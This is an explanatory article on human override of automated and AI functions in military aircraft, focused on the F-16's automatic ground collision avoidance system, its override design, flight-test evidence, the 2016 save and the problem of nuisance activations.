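# Human override of automated and AI functions in military aircraft, and how to test it

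## What overriding an automated function in a military aircraft means

An automated function is a device or software that independently does a task a person used to do (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). In military aircraft, some automated functions hold an altitude or limit how hard the aircraft can turn. Others warn the crew of high ground, and on some fighters the software takes over the controls to avoid a crash. Crews can usually override such a function, which means stopping it, switching it off or disregarding it. Air forces count on override as a safeguard, including for functions built with artificial intelligence (AI).

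In the simplest case, an F-16 pilot is flying low over hills when the automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, predicts that the aircraft will hit a hillside if it stays on its current path. The system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up hard without any input from the pilot. The pilot feels the pull-up and, if it is unwanted, presses a switch on the control stick to regain control.

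Auto GCAS exists to prevent controlled flight into terrain, an accident in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising how close the ground is. Darkness, cloud, a wrong altimeter setting or preoccupation with another task can cause this. The pilot usually feels no alarm until very late.

Auto GCAS also protects pilots who cannot act at all. In a hard turn or pull-up, the pilot weighs several times the normal amount, and blood drains from the head faster than the heart can pump it back. This can cause G-LOC, a loss of consciousness from high acceleration that commonly lasts ten to fifteen seconds and is followed by a similar period of confusion. An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 450 knots loses about 540 feet every second, so it descends some 6,400 feet during twelve seconds of unconsciousness, and nearly 13,000 feet in total after twelve more seconds of confusion.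 A pilot with G-LOC cannot use an override switch, while a pilot heading for controlled flight into terrain can press it but is mistaken about where the ground is.

### Ways of overriding

Interrupting a function stops one automatic manoeuvre but leaves the function available for the next. Switching it off disables it until someone re-engages it, so it cannot make any recovery that becomes necessary in the meantime. If a function only gives advice, the crew overrides it by ignoring it. For example, a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) sounds an alarm about rising ground but does not fly the aircraft, so a crew that carries on as before has overridden it.

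If the pilot of an F-16 does nothing, Auto GCAS therefore flies the recovery, whereas an aircraft with TAWS continues towards the hill unless its crew acts. This happens whether the crew judged the warning false, failed to take it in, or was unconscious.

Crews can also lower a function's protection level. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list adjustable risk settings among the design principles of Auto GCAS, because the same intervention can be welcome on one mission and a nuisance on another. This is not strictly an override, since the function still acts, only later or in fewer situations. But if the new setting misses an encounter that the old one would have caught, the pilot has no more protection in that encounter than with the function off.

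### The argument from dispensability

People often defend imperfect automation on the grounds that the operator can override it. They argue that a fault does little harm because the operator can see what the function contributes and can do without it. Setting the function aside would leave the operator no worse off than in an aircraft that never had it.

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee report on how the US Air Force should test AI, sorts AI into "elements" (single components of a larger system, such as a route planner or ground avoidance), independent systems, and joint systems in which a person and a machine share a task. With an element, the committee writes, a pilot might only be able to turn off or ignore the output, for example by turning off ground avoidance. Even that assumes the element's contribution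 was "obvious and accessible".

A pilot can only accept or reject the output of an embedded component. The National Academies committee does not infer that this makes the component tolerable. Its proviso about contributions that are neither obvious nor accessible still matters, because a pilot cannot switch them off. Later in the report, the committee names direct human intervention as an option for researchers to explore in protecting AI systems under attack.

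### Six assumptions

For override to make an aircraft safer, six things have to hold.

- *Recognition*: the operator can tell what the function is doing, and can tell it apart from a fault elsewhere or from the weather.
- *Separability*: the aircraft is flyable without the function.
- *Time*: after the operator notices a problem, enough time remains to decide, act and recover.
- *Judgement*: the operator is conscious and better informed than the function about the point on which they differ.
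- *Fallback*: the mode or controller that flies the aircraft after the override starts from a safe state, and the crew has practised the change.
- *Mechanism*: the override path (everything between the operator's decision and its effect, including the cue, the control, the software, any data link and the aircraft's response) works even when the function has failed.

Recognition and separability are explicit assumptions in the argument from dispensability. The argument also depends on unstated assumptions about time, judgement, fallback and mechanism, which are at least as easy to get wrong.

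A pilot can fly without some of an aircraft's automated functions but not others. Pilots flew the F-16 for decades without Auto GCAS, but they could not fly it without the flight control computers, which continuously correct an airframe designed to be unstable at subsonic speeds.

Hobbs and Li use the term "human-on-the-loop" when a machine acts by itself under a person's supervision, and they consider this suitable where human decisions may come too slowly. But if designers automate a task because people are too slow for it, the supervisor will probably have little time to override the automation when it goes wrong. The National Academies committee raises a related concern that an AI-enabled machine may work faster than its operator is used to or comfortable with.

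Auto GCAS makes it harder to assume that the pilot's judgement is better than the system's. According to Hobbs and Li, the system manoeuvres only after the point at which a human pilot would have done so, so an activation is some evidence that the pilot has missed something. A pilot who disagrees may still be right, for instance if the system has the wrong position for the aircraft. But the pilot's certainty is not enough to show this, because pilots who are about to fly into a hillside also feel certain.

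An override can succeed and still leave the aircraft in trouble. Bill Gray, a test pilot, has flown with experimental controllers as the safety pilot, the person aboard who can disengage the controller under test. He told the aviation outlet The Air Current that after an automatic handover, things still look as though they are going badly, then slowly improve. A pilot who has never practised that moment may well make the situation worse. The override itself may also fail if its switch sends its signal through the same computer as the failed function.

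Let *f* be the number of times a function acts harmfully by mistake, and *c* the share of those cases that the operator stops in time. Let *t* be the number of times it acts correctly, and *w* the share of those that the operator stops by mistake. If every error of either kind loses an aircraft, an interrupt switch saves *fc* aircraft and loses *tw*, so it improves safety only when *fc* is greater than *tw*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the function acts correctly ten times for every harmful activation. If an operator stops every harmful activation but also one correct activation in ten, the switch loses as many aircraft as it saves. Good recognition, enough time, a sound fallback and a working mechanism all raise *c*, and good judgement lowers *w*.

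Switching the function off has a larger downside, because the operator loses every necessary recovery until someone re-engages it. Most nuisance activations, meaning automatic manoeuvres or warnings that the pilot did not need, cause no damage, but they spoil the pilot's manoeuvre and reduce trust. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot thought that a single mistake by a ground collision avoidance system would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

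### Rules written by engineers and behaviour learned from data

Auto GCAS is the standard example of a pilot overriding a machine, and writers on AI often use it. The example needs care because Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as Hobbs and Li point out. Engineers wrote its rules, and it always responds with the same simple roll to wings level and pull-up. The National Academies committee defines AI broadly, so it lists ground avoidance alongside machine learning for target detection. It also warns that the systems on the list differ, since engineers can prove a route-planning algorithm correct without much difficulty, while a neural network that detects targets has a very different structure and different weaknesses.

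The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes more sharply between programs that follow human-written rules and components that learn. It calls the rule-following programs "procedural AI" and treats them as "just software" that testers can evaluate with standard methods. To build a learned component, developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it has acquired its own procedure. That procedure is stored in the model's parameters, which generally have no plain meaning in terms of the task. Some computer-vision models have hundreds of millions of parameters.

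Pilots most need to know where failures will occur. An ordinary aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly within its performance envelope, a range of speeds, altitudes and weather, and engineers know from physics where the exceptions are, such as near the speed of sound. In many learned models, however, a small change in the input can cause a sudden, large change in the output. The Department of Defense warns that unacceptable behaviour may then appear intermittently throughout the range of conditions, with no theory to predict where, and that testers will struggle to describe the bad regions concisely to operators.

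This weakens recognition and judgement in particular. The National Academies committee observes that crews come to trust a complex system such as terrain-following radar partly because their training covers its expected failure modes. If testers cannot list those modes for a learned component, crews will find its failures harder to recognise. The component may also give no sign of trouble, since learned models cannot reliably detect when their inputs fall outside what they were trained on. With reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to reach a goal, individual choices can be judged right or wrong only once the task is over. A pilot who sees a strange manoeuvre midway through may be unable to tell whether it is a mistake or a good move that no human would have tried.

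The remaining assumptions, that the aircraft can fly without a component and that the disengage switch works, depend less on learning than on how engineers connected the parts. Written rules don't guarantee recognition either. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner involved a function with written rules, and the National Academies committee calls them a glaring example of poor human-system design.

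Auto GCAS also has a different role in the aircraft from a learned flight controller. Hobbs and Li present it as a case of runtime assurance, a design in which a trusted monitor limits or replaces the output of a less trusted controller. In the F-16, Auto GCAS is the monitor and the pilot is the less trusted controller. When a neural network flies the aircraft, the network is the less trusted controller. A safety pilot who disengages the network is overriding the part that engineers understand least, while a pilot who interrupts Auto GCAS is overriding the part they understand best. The F-16's record is therefore good evidence about how pilots behave when software takes the controls from them, but weak evidence about how well they would catch a learned controller's errors.

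### The "governable" principle

US defence policy requires the ability to override. Under one of the ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020, AI systems must be governable. According to the 2025 guidebook, this means commanders should be able to use a system with high confidence that it will perform as intended. The forces using it must also be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended and undesirable behaviour. The principles also cover procedural AI, so they can apply to a rule-based function even though it poses no new problem for testers.

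Of the six assumptions, the wording covers only recognition, which "detect" requires, and a mechanism, which "disengage or deactivate" requires. It does not address whether the operator will have time, be conscious, or know better than the machine, or what will fly the aircraft next. The department's directive on autonomous weapons comes closer to requiring a fallback. Before formal development begins, reviewers must verify that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time the commander intended, obtain further orders, or terminate the engagement. Terminating can be a safe state for a weapon, but an aircraft whose controller has just been disengaged is still in the air, possibly low and nose-down, and something else has to fly it at once.

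## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system and its pilot override

An F-16 pilot who interrupts an Auto GCAS recovery takes back control of an aircraft that is close to the last point at which anyone could save it. How close depends on when the system begins its recovery. The engineers who chose that timing had to satisfy pilots who were tired of false alarms and wanted to be able to stop any recovery they disagreed with.

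The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took about 25 years to develop, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012). A first version flew in the mid-1980s on the Advanced Fighter Technology Integration (AFTI) F-16, a research aircraft, to protect crews who were testing an automated attack system. It measured height with a radar altimeter, which points straight down, so it could not detect a hill ahead. In 1992 the developers switched to a digital terrain map. The US and Swedish air forces tested a fuller version on an F-16D in 1998, but the hardware it needed was too expensive for the fleet. Later upgrades to the F-16 removed that obstacle, and after more flight tests the US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS in autumn 2014.

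The Air Force had tried warnings first. A warning has to sound early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and pull up, so it often sounds when the pilot was about to pull up anyway. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learn to tune such warnings out or turn the systems off. Other pilots missed the warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Griffin and colleagues add that extra training did not prevent these accidents, and that neither total nor recent flying experience affected the accident rate. An automatic recovery doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can begin when a warning would be too late.

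### How the system times a recovery

Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position using satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's motion. It places that position on a stored map of ground heights, so it can check the terrain several miles away in any direction.

The software then selects the part of the map that matters for the next few seconds, a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft. In a turn the fan leans into the turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction. The software divides this area into strips at right angles to the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each strip. These points form a side profile of the terrain, in which every hill counts as if it lay directly on the aircraft's track.

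The software next predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g, at which the pilot weighs five times as much as normal. It uses this path to determine when to trigger a recovery, and recalculates it continually. The 1998 version simulated the aircraft's full motion during the roll and switched to a simpler calculation for the pull-up. It accounted for the fuel already burned, the weight and drag of any weapons, and the delay in its own processing.

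Finally, the software compares the recovery path with the terrain line. As long as the path clears the line by at least a safety buffer, the system does nothing, even if the aircraft is pointing at a mountain. When any part of the path touches the buffer, the system starts the recovery.

In *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, on the website F-16.net, an Aviation Week writer who flew in the back seat of the 1998 test aircraft describes how the system recovers the aircraft. About five seconds before the autopilot takes over, two chevrons appear on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and move towards each other. When their points meet, a voice calls "Fly-up!" and the autopilot takes control. If the aircraft is upside down, the autopilot first pushes the nose towards the sky, which throws the crew up against their straps. It then rolls the aircraft at 180 degrees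 per second and starts pulling once the bank is less than 90 degrees. The g builds at about 4 g per second. If the aircraft is too slow to hold 5 g, the autopilot pulls as hard as the wing allows. On one such recovery, a loose data cartridge, heavier than a videotape, smashed through the cover of its case and hit the canopy.

The system holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is climbing clear of the terrain. The voice then announces "You got it!" and the pilot has control again. If the system released control as soon as the predicted path cleared the ground, it might have to take over again a fraction of a second later.

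*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1995 study of how late an automatic recovery must start to avoid being a nuisance. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g levels, and recovered hard when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The researchers expressed the timing as "time available", the number of seconds between the start of a recovery and the last moment at which the same recovery would just scrape the ground. They classed a recovery as nuisance-free if it started with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

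The criterion also means that a pilot who interrupts a nuisance-free recovery by mistake has less than a second and a half to realise it and start the same recovery again. The chevrons give some notice before the system acts, but only to a pilot who is conscious and looking at them. Many other collision avoidance systems also do not intervene until danger is near, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes. This is a basic form of runtime assurance.

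### Three priorities and the pilot's controls

The designers ranked three requirements, from highest to lowest: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. If two conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the system must become inactive when a recovery might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the Air Force's Airman Magazine, explains the ranking. To do no harm, the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation. To avoid interfering, it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation. Preventing collisions ranks last. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical in getting pilots to accept the system.

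Four of the detailed requirements listed by Hobbs and colleagues give the pilot some control over the system. The pilot must be able to interrupt a manoeuvre and start one manually (both under "do no harm"), and to switch the system off and select its protection level (both under "do not interfere"). This grouping makes sense if the interrupt mainly protects against a recovery that is itself dangerous, while the off switch and protection level are for missions in which recoveries would get in the way.

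Manual activation is the opposite of an override, since the pilot asks the automation to take over. In the 1998 aircraft, pilots did this by pulling the gun trigger. Fabara (2012) reported for the Air Force, in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, that the fleet's version has a Pilot Activated Recovery System, which disoriented pilots can use to hand over the recovery. The automatic recovery covers pilots who have not realised they are disoriented and so would not activate the system themselves.

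The pilot can choose between two protection levels. "Norm" has buffers adequate for most flying, and "min" shrinks them so that the pilot can fly very low without nuisance activations. The 1998 version instead let the pilot set a minimum height above the terrain, which this section calls the floor.

The requirements also help pilots recognize a recovery, because the system must signal when one starts and ends. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots liked the fixed roll and pull-up because it was familiar and matched their training. A pilot who feels that maneuver begin and hears the voice call "Fly-up!" has little reason to mistake it for a fault elsewhere.

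The automatic recovery has to stay inactive in several states:

- a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS has failed;
- the aircraft is refuelling in the air;
- the angle of attack, between the wing and the oncoming air, is excessively high;
- the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery, in which case the system must inform the pilot;
- the aircraft is landing.

On the 1998 aircraft, lowering the landing gear put the system on standby, and raising the gear reactivated it. Opening the refuelling door or selecting the alternate flaps also deactivated the system.

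Griffin and colleagues report that several F-16 operators also asked for protection during landing, but that a study found a high potential for nuisance recoveries, because an aircraft on approach is supposed to fly towards the ground. They proposed an automatic landing aid instead. In all of these states, the pilot is as unprotected as if they had switched the system off, but has not chosen to be.

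The failure rule guards against Auto GCAS itself causing a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation system that leads the software to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, engineers placed integrity monitors inside the flight control system that allow a recovery only after checking that the other components are working properly. These monitors also let the designers run some of the software on computers without backups, while the part that moves the controls had to meet the certification standard for flight-critical equipment.

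### How much authority the pilot should have

The 1998 testers had to decide whether simply moving the stick during a recovery should count as an override, because a requirement that the pilot can interrupt a recovery does not specify this.

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, and they had reasonable grounds. The software can use the wrong position or faulty terrain data. Auto GCAS also has no information about other aircraft, so a sudden 5 g pull-up could take an F-16 into the path of its wingman. In both cases a conscious pilot may have better information than the system, but could not act on it without a way to stop the recovery. Being able to turn the system off also made pilots trust it more, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

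The test team therefore began by letting the pilot override the automatic recovery at any time, but the results changed their minds. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director for the AFTI F-16, told the Aviation Week writer that even a slight override in the wrong direction would take the aircraft below the floor. In recoveries at raised g, a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude. Discussions with F-22 test pilots also influenced the team.

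The testers then made the system ignore the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery, but let the pilot pull harder than the autopilot, up to the angle-of-attack limit. To stop the recovery, the pilot could press the paddle switch, a lever at the base of the control stick, or push the stick with 19 pounds of force.

This account comes from one interview. The Dutch aerospace institute NLR repeats it in a list of aviation hazards but cites the same article, and Skoog gave no count of the override runs or of the pilots who flew them. Still, the size of the effect is plausible. The pull-up builds at about 4 g per second, so an input that drops the aircraft back to 1 g adds another second while the g returns. A roll input can be just as harmful. At the autopilot's roll rate, the aircraft banks 54 degrees in 0.3 seconds. At that angle, only 2.9 of the 5 g act upwards, and gravity cancels 1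 g of that, so the aircraft curves away from the ground less than half as fast as it would with its wings level.

The engineers could also argue that an activation is a sign that the pilot has missed something, and that a disoriented pilot can easily push the wrong way. Colonel Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician who reviewed the service's accident records from 2003, saw a similar problem. He told Shapiro that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

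F-16 engineers had accepted the same reasoning for spins. When an F-16 is falling upside down in a deep stall, the pilot is supposed to stop the aircraft's rotation with the rudder pedals, but a disoriented pilot may press the wrong one. Griffin and colleagues describe software that disconnects the pedals and applies the correct rudder, but only while the pilot holds down a separate switch, so the pilot still decides when a recovery is necessary.

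The Auto GCAS compromise similarly distinguishes between deciding to stop a recovery and interfering with it by accident. Ignoring roll and yaw inputs lowers *w* in the earlier calculation, the share of correct recoveries that the pilot spoils. The paddle switch preserves most of *c*, the share of harmful recoveries that the pilot stops, because a pilot who is sure that the system is wrong can still take back full control with one action. However, the pilot cannot steer around another aircraft while keeping the pull-up, since the only way to roll is to give up the recovery completely.

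The 19-pound push is harder to assess. It is presumably a forward push on the stick, which would lower the nose, the wrong direction in almost any ground recovery. The force required should filter out small or accidental inputs. Tests with disoriented pilots could show whether it also filters out a hard push from a frightened pilot who believes the aircraft is climbing, but Skoog mentioned no such tests.

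One reason for giving pilots authority over the system is that they may know things the software does not. A successor, the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto-ICAS), reduces this gap by combining ground avoidance with avoidance of other aircraft. Aviation Week's Guy Norris flew on a test of it, and a Norwegian aviation blog reposted his report as *acas for jagerfly veldig informativt* (2017). Two F-16s approached each other head-on between two mountains, separated vertically by 1,200 feet that the software had been set to ignore. Both aircraft banked right and pulled 5 g in a climbing turn that avoided the mountains and each other.

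### Which design reached the fleet

The later programme revised the design of the 1998 prototype aircraft. Fabara reports further changes after 2010 to the predicted trajectories, the automatic recoveries, the altitude buffers and the pilot's controls and displays. The AFTI rules on override may therefore have changed before Auto GCAS entered service.

The fleet version clearly kept the full interrupt. Fabara wrote that the pilot could terminate the recovery at any time in the version bound for the fleet, and Lockheed Martin's own description of the system, *Auto GCAS*, mentions a pilot override function. The fleet version also seems to have kept the pilot's authority to pull harder than the autopilot. In the best-known save, in 2016, the student pilot woke up during the recovery and added g, which would have been impossible if the system had ignored every stick input.

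The evidence for the roll and yaw lockout is more indirect. Griffin and colleagues write that the software that flies the recovery must be able to "at times cancel out pilot inputs". This fits the AFTI compromise and rules out a design in which the pilot's stick always prevails. But they do not specify which inputs, and neither they nor Fabara mentions the 19-pound push. At most, these sources support the conclusion that the fielded aircraft has a complete interrupt, accepts some added pull and suppresses some other inputs.

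Older F-16s may behave differently because their flight control computers are analogue and have no software to modify. For these aircraft, Griffin and colleagues designed a digital module that adds recovery commands to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals before the analogue computers process them. To cancel a pilot's input, the module presumably has to add an equal and opposite signal. Testers would have to check the override path separately on these aircraft, even though the recovery looks the same from the cockpit.

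### The 2016 save in numbers

In May 2016 a student pilot was practising air combat over Arizona when he lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell into a dive from just over 17,000 feet with its engine in full afterburner. A voice in the cockpit warned him of his altitude, and his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, radioed "Two, recover" three times from another aircraft. The student did not respond to either. He would almost certainly have died with a system that only gave warnings.

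The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death*, quoting Aviation Week, reports that Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The student regained consciousness, pulled back on the stick and briefly raised the g above the system's standard level. The aircraft descended to about 4,370 feet above sea level, and the lowest radar altimeter reading was 2,940 feet above the ground. Less than 30 seconds had passed since the loss of control. O'Sullivan said afterwards that he could not tell at first whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft.

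These numbers show what a brief mistaken override costs in a steep dive. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) and AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* both describe the aircraft as 55 degrees nose-down. A speed of 652 knots is 335 metres per second, and the downward part of it is

335 × sin 55° ≈ 275 metres per second, or about 900 feet per second.

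The aircraft therefore descends about 80 metres (270 feet) in 0.3 seconds. This assumes that the override only delays the pull-up and that the flight path stays straight during the delay. The aircraft would lose more height if the pilot's input steepened the dive.

The inputs are approximate. The War Zone reports that the nose was almost 50 degrees down a little earlier in the dive, and at that angle the loss would be about 250 feet. The calculation also treats 652 knots as true airspeed. If it was indicated airspeed, which reads low at altitude, the aircraft was descending faster and the loss was larger. Either way, the result agrees with the "hundreds of feet" that Skoog reported from the tests.

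The recovery itself used far more height than that. For an aircraft that pulls *n* g at constant speed *V* from a dive angle *γ*, the height lost before it is level is

(*V*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) / (*n* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With 335 metres per second, 5 g and 55 degrees this comes to about 1,160 metres, or 3,800 feet. The aircraft actually lost 4,390 feet, which leaves roughly 600 feet for the roll upright and the time the g took to build. The formula is only a rough check, since the speed changed and the student pulled harder than 5 g for a moment. It does show why the last chance to recover comes long before the impact. If the ground was about level, the aircraft was still some eight seconds from hitting it when the recovery began.

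A 0.3-second mistake would probably not have killed this student, because the 270 feet lost in that time is less than a tenth of the 2,940 feet he had to spare. That clearance equals more than three seconds of descent at the initial rate, about twice what the 1.5-second criterion would suggest. His own pull probably contributed to it. The buffers may have too, along with the practice of treating the highest ground in each strip as if it lay directly ahead.

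The margin was much smaller in a 1998 test run that simulated the same kind of accident. The test aircraft was also 55 degrees nose-down when the recovery began, at a true airspeed of 530 knots, and it bottomed out 280 feet above the floor. It was descending at about 730 feet per second when the recovery began, so a 0.3-second delay would have reduced the margin by about 220 feet, to 60 feet.

A pilot still confused after G-LOC is a poor judge of whether to override the system. This student happened to pull, which was the only stick input the AFTI compromise allowed and also the one that helped. If he had rolled the aircraft instead, the outcome might have depended on whether the fleet's version of the system ignores roll inputs.

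### Testing recoveries and nuisance activations

Flight testers had to show that Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft when necessary and does not activate otherwise. The second is harder to show because a nuisance activation could occur during any ordinary manoeuvre.

In the 1998 programme, the team flew 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres, many of them dives at the ground or at the sides of mountains. *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues, 1998) describes long preparations that included modifying the aircraft, building a mobile control room and reviewing the test plan for safety. Engineers in the control room watched the aircraft's speed, dive angle, bank and distance from the terrain, and called an abort if any value left its limits. For a simulated blackout in a steep dive, the tolerances were 10 degrees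 of dive angle, 20 degrees of bank and 50 knots of speed. The pilot could also pull the gun trigger to start a recovery at once.

Testers made the dives survivable by raising the floor, so that the software treated empty air as ground. None of the programme's pilots would dive at a mountain with the floor below 100 feet. On the demonstration flight for the Aviation Week writer, the test pilot, Prosser, flew these runs:

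| Run | Floor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on night-vision goggles loses the horizon and lets the nose drop | 500 ft | Recovery; climbing about 600 ft above a dry lakebed |
| Pilot looks back at a bomb's impact while banked 135 degrees | Not given | Abort at a 28-degree dive; manual recovery about 1 second early |
| Wings-level flight at a mountain at 465 knots | 700 ft | Recovery; 1,040 ft above the mountain |
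| 30-degree dive at a mountainside | 2,000 ft | Recovery began 2,750 ft above the ground |
| Pilot loses consciousness in a 5 g turn | 6,000 ft | One abort for excess speed, then a recovery 280 ft above the floor |
| Tactical route at about 200 ft and 520–560 knots | 50 ft | No nuisance activation |
| Run over smooth desert at 100–150 ft and about 500 knots | 50 ft | No nuisance activation |

The low-level runs tested whether the system would make nuisance recoveries. Prosser flew over power lines and ridges and through cuts in the mountains, and rolled upside down to pull down the far side of ridges, all without triggering one. He then deliberately crossed a peak at the height of the floor to show that the system responded to a marginal violation with a brief, gentle bump. These results come from one flight by one pilot, who knew exactly how the system worked.

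The programme that preceded the fleet version was much larger, though its published totals do not match. Shapiro gives 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures by autumn 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, while Fabara reports more than 2,000. Some of the totals may include recoveries that pilots started themselves, or cover different phases of the work. On the final flight, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, the crew flew low between Edwards Air Force Base, Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada to look for nuisance activations. They also flew profiles typical of past F-16 accidents.

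These figures are much stronger evidence about recoveries than about nuisance activations. If 1,670 recoveries produced no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate under similar conditions is below about one in 560. Nuisance activations have to be counted over hours of ordinary flying, and 141 hours is a small sample. Even if none had occurred in that time, the same method would only rule out rates above one every 47 hours. Griffin and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that each F-16 flies 300 hours a year. At that rate, an aircraft could still produce six nuisance activations a year. Testers therefore could not rely on flight hours alone and had to choose the manoeuvres most likely to provoke a nuisance activation.

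In a 2017 test of Auto-ICAS, the crew disabled the automatic recoveries but left on a tone that would sound whenever the system would have acted. This let them count unwanted activations without a recovery interrupting the manoeuvre or causing sudden movements while two aircraft were close together. In a series of mock gun attacks, the test pilot, Major Jameel Janjua of the Royal Canadian Air Force, chased another F-16 through a violent evasive turn and came within 375 feet of it, well inside the 500-foot limit for training, but the tone never sounded. Later the crew flew at 300 feet and 450 knots and crossed one ridge at 250 feet. A separate altitude warning went off, but the Auto GCAS chevrons did not appear.

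Engineers still treat nuisance activations as an unsolved problem in general. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) proposes a new control method partly to prevent premature activations and false alarms. "If someone turns it off, what good is it?" Janjua told Norris, explaining why he looked so hard for them.

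## Whether pilots leave ground collision avoidance switched on

Before Auto GCAS, the US Air Force fitted the F-16 with six manual warning systems to stop pilots flying into the ground. Amy Burns, who managed collision avoidance work at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed even with all six installed. The warnings often came too early, so pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched the systems off.

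A Pentagon study had already found the same thing. After the Secretary of Defense ordered the services in 2003 to halve their accidents, a safety council studied what that would take for fighter and attack aircraft. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the study's two main findings: the rate of controlled flight into terrain had stayed the same despite the added warnings, and fighters could meet the target only with Auto GCAS.

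We can't tell from the unchanged rate how many pilots had switched their warnings off, since an unconscious or disoriented pilot may not respond correctly even to a warning that is on. Niedober and colleagues credit terrain warning systems with a significant reduction in these crashes across aviation. Early warnings interrupt airline crews much less, because airliners rarely manoeuvre hard near the ground.

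### What nuisance activations do to a pilot's reasons

Some invented figures illustrate how nuisance activations affect the decision to switch a system off. Suppose a pilot needs an automatic recovery once in 100,000 flight hours. One version of the system also makes a nuisance activation every 1,000 hours, and a quieter version makes one every 100,000 hours. The pilot flies 200 hours a year for 15 years, or 3,000 hours in all.

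| Invented example | Noisy version | Quiet version |
|---|---|---|
| Needed recoveries per 100,000 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Nuisance activations per 100,000 hours | 100 | 1 |
| Share of activations that are needed | about 1% | 50% |
| Chance that a pilot has at least one nuisance activation in a career | 95% | 3% |
| Chance that a pilot needs at least one recovery in a career | 3% | 3% |

Nearly every pilot of the noisy version would experience about three unwanted recoveries and no useful one, and could truthfully tell colleagues that the system had only interfered with their flying. A squadron of 25 such pilots would have five unwanted recoveries a year and one save every twenty years.

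The share of needed activations matters most when the aircraft starts to pull up and the pilot has to decide whether to interrupt. With the noisy version, a pilot who assumes the recovery is unnecessary is right 99 times in 100, so pressing the paddle switch to interrupt it could easily become a habit, which would be fatal when the recovery was needed.

Switching the system off for a whole flight is a different decision. If a crash costs *L*, one nuisance activation costs *d*, and the two kinds of activation occur at rates *r* (needed) and *n* (nuisance), leaving the system on is worthwhile as long as

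*r* × *L* > *n* × *d*.

The noisy version is therefore worth leaving on if a nuisance activation does less than a hundredth of the harm of a crash. A spoiled practice attack does far less harm than that compared with losing an aircraft and its pilot, so the pilot should leave even the noisy version on, although 99 per cent of its recoveries are unnecessary.

The answer can change if a nuisance activation is itself dangerous, as a sudden pull-up in close formation would be, or if pilots think the average risk does not apply to them. A pilot who feels a hundred times less likely than others to hit the ground will tolerate a nuisance activation only if it is at most one ten-thousandth as bad as a crash.

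Pilots may also switch the system off only for the kinds of flying in which it bothers them, and this can reduce protection more than it seems to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that low flying takes up 10 per cent of a pilot's hours but accounts for 80 per cent of the needed recoveries. A pilot who switches the system off only for low flying loses 80 per cent of the protection, even though the system is on for 90 per cent of the time.

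### Making the system quieter

The F-16's designers used a 1.5-second criterion for starting a recovery to try to prevent the nuisance recoveries that lead pilots to switch the system off. Earlier attempts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground instead of by time.

Niedober and colleagues explain that this 1.5 seconds also served as an error budget. The software has only estimates of the aircraft's position, the terrain's height and how quickly the aircraft will respond, so it has to start the recovery early enough to cover the errors in all three. If that takes more than 1.5 seconds, pilots will find the recoveries premature. Better maps and sensors therefore reduce nuisance activations. Burns told Air Force Magazine that the system was designed to act with a margin of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds, well within the budget. But a margin that small leaves a pilot who interrupts a needed recovery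 even less time to correct the mistake.

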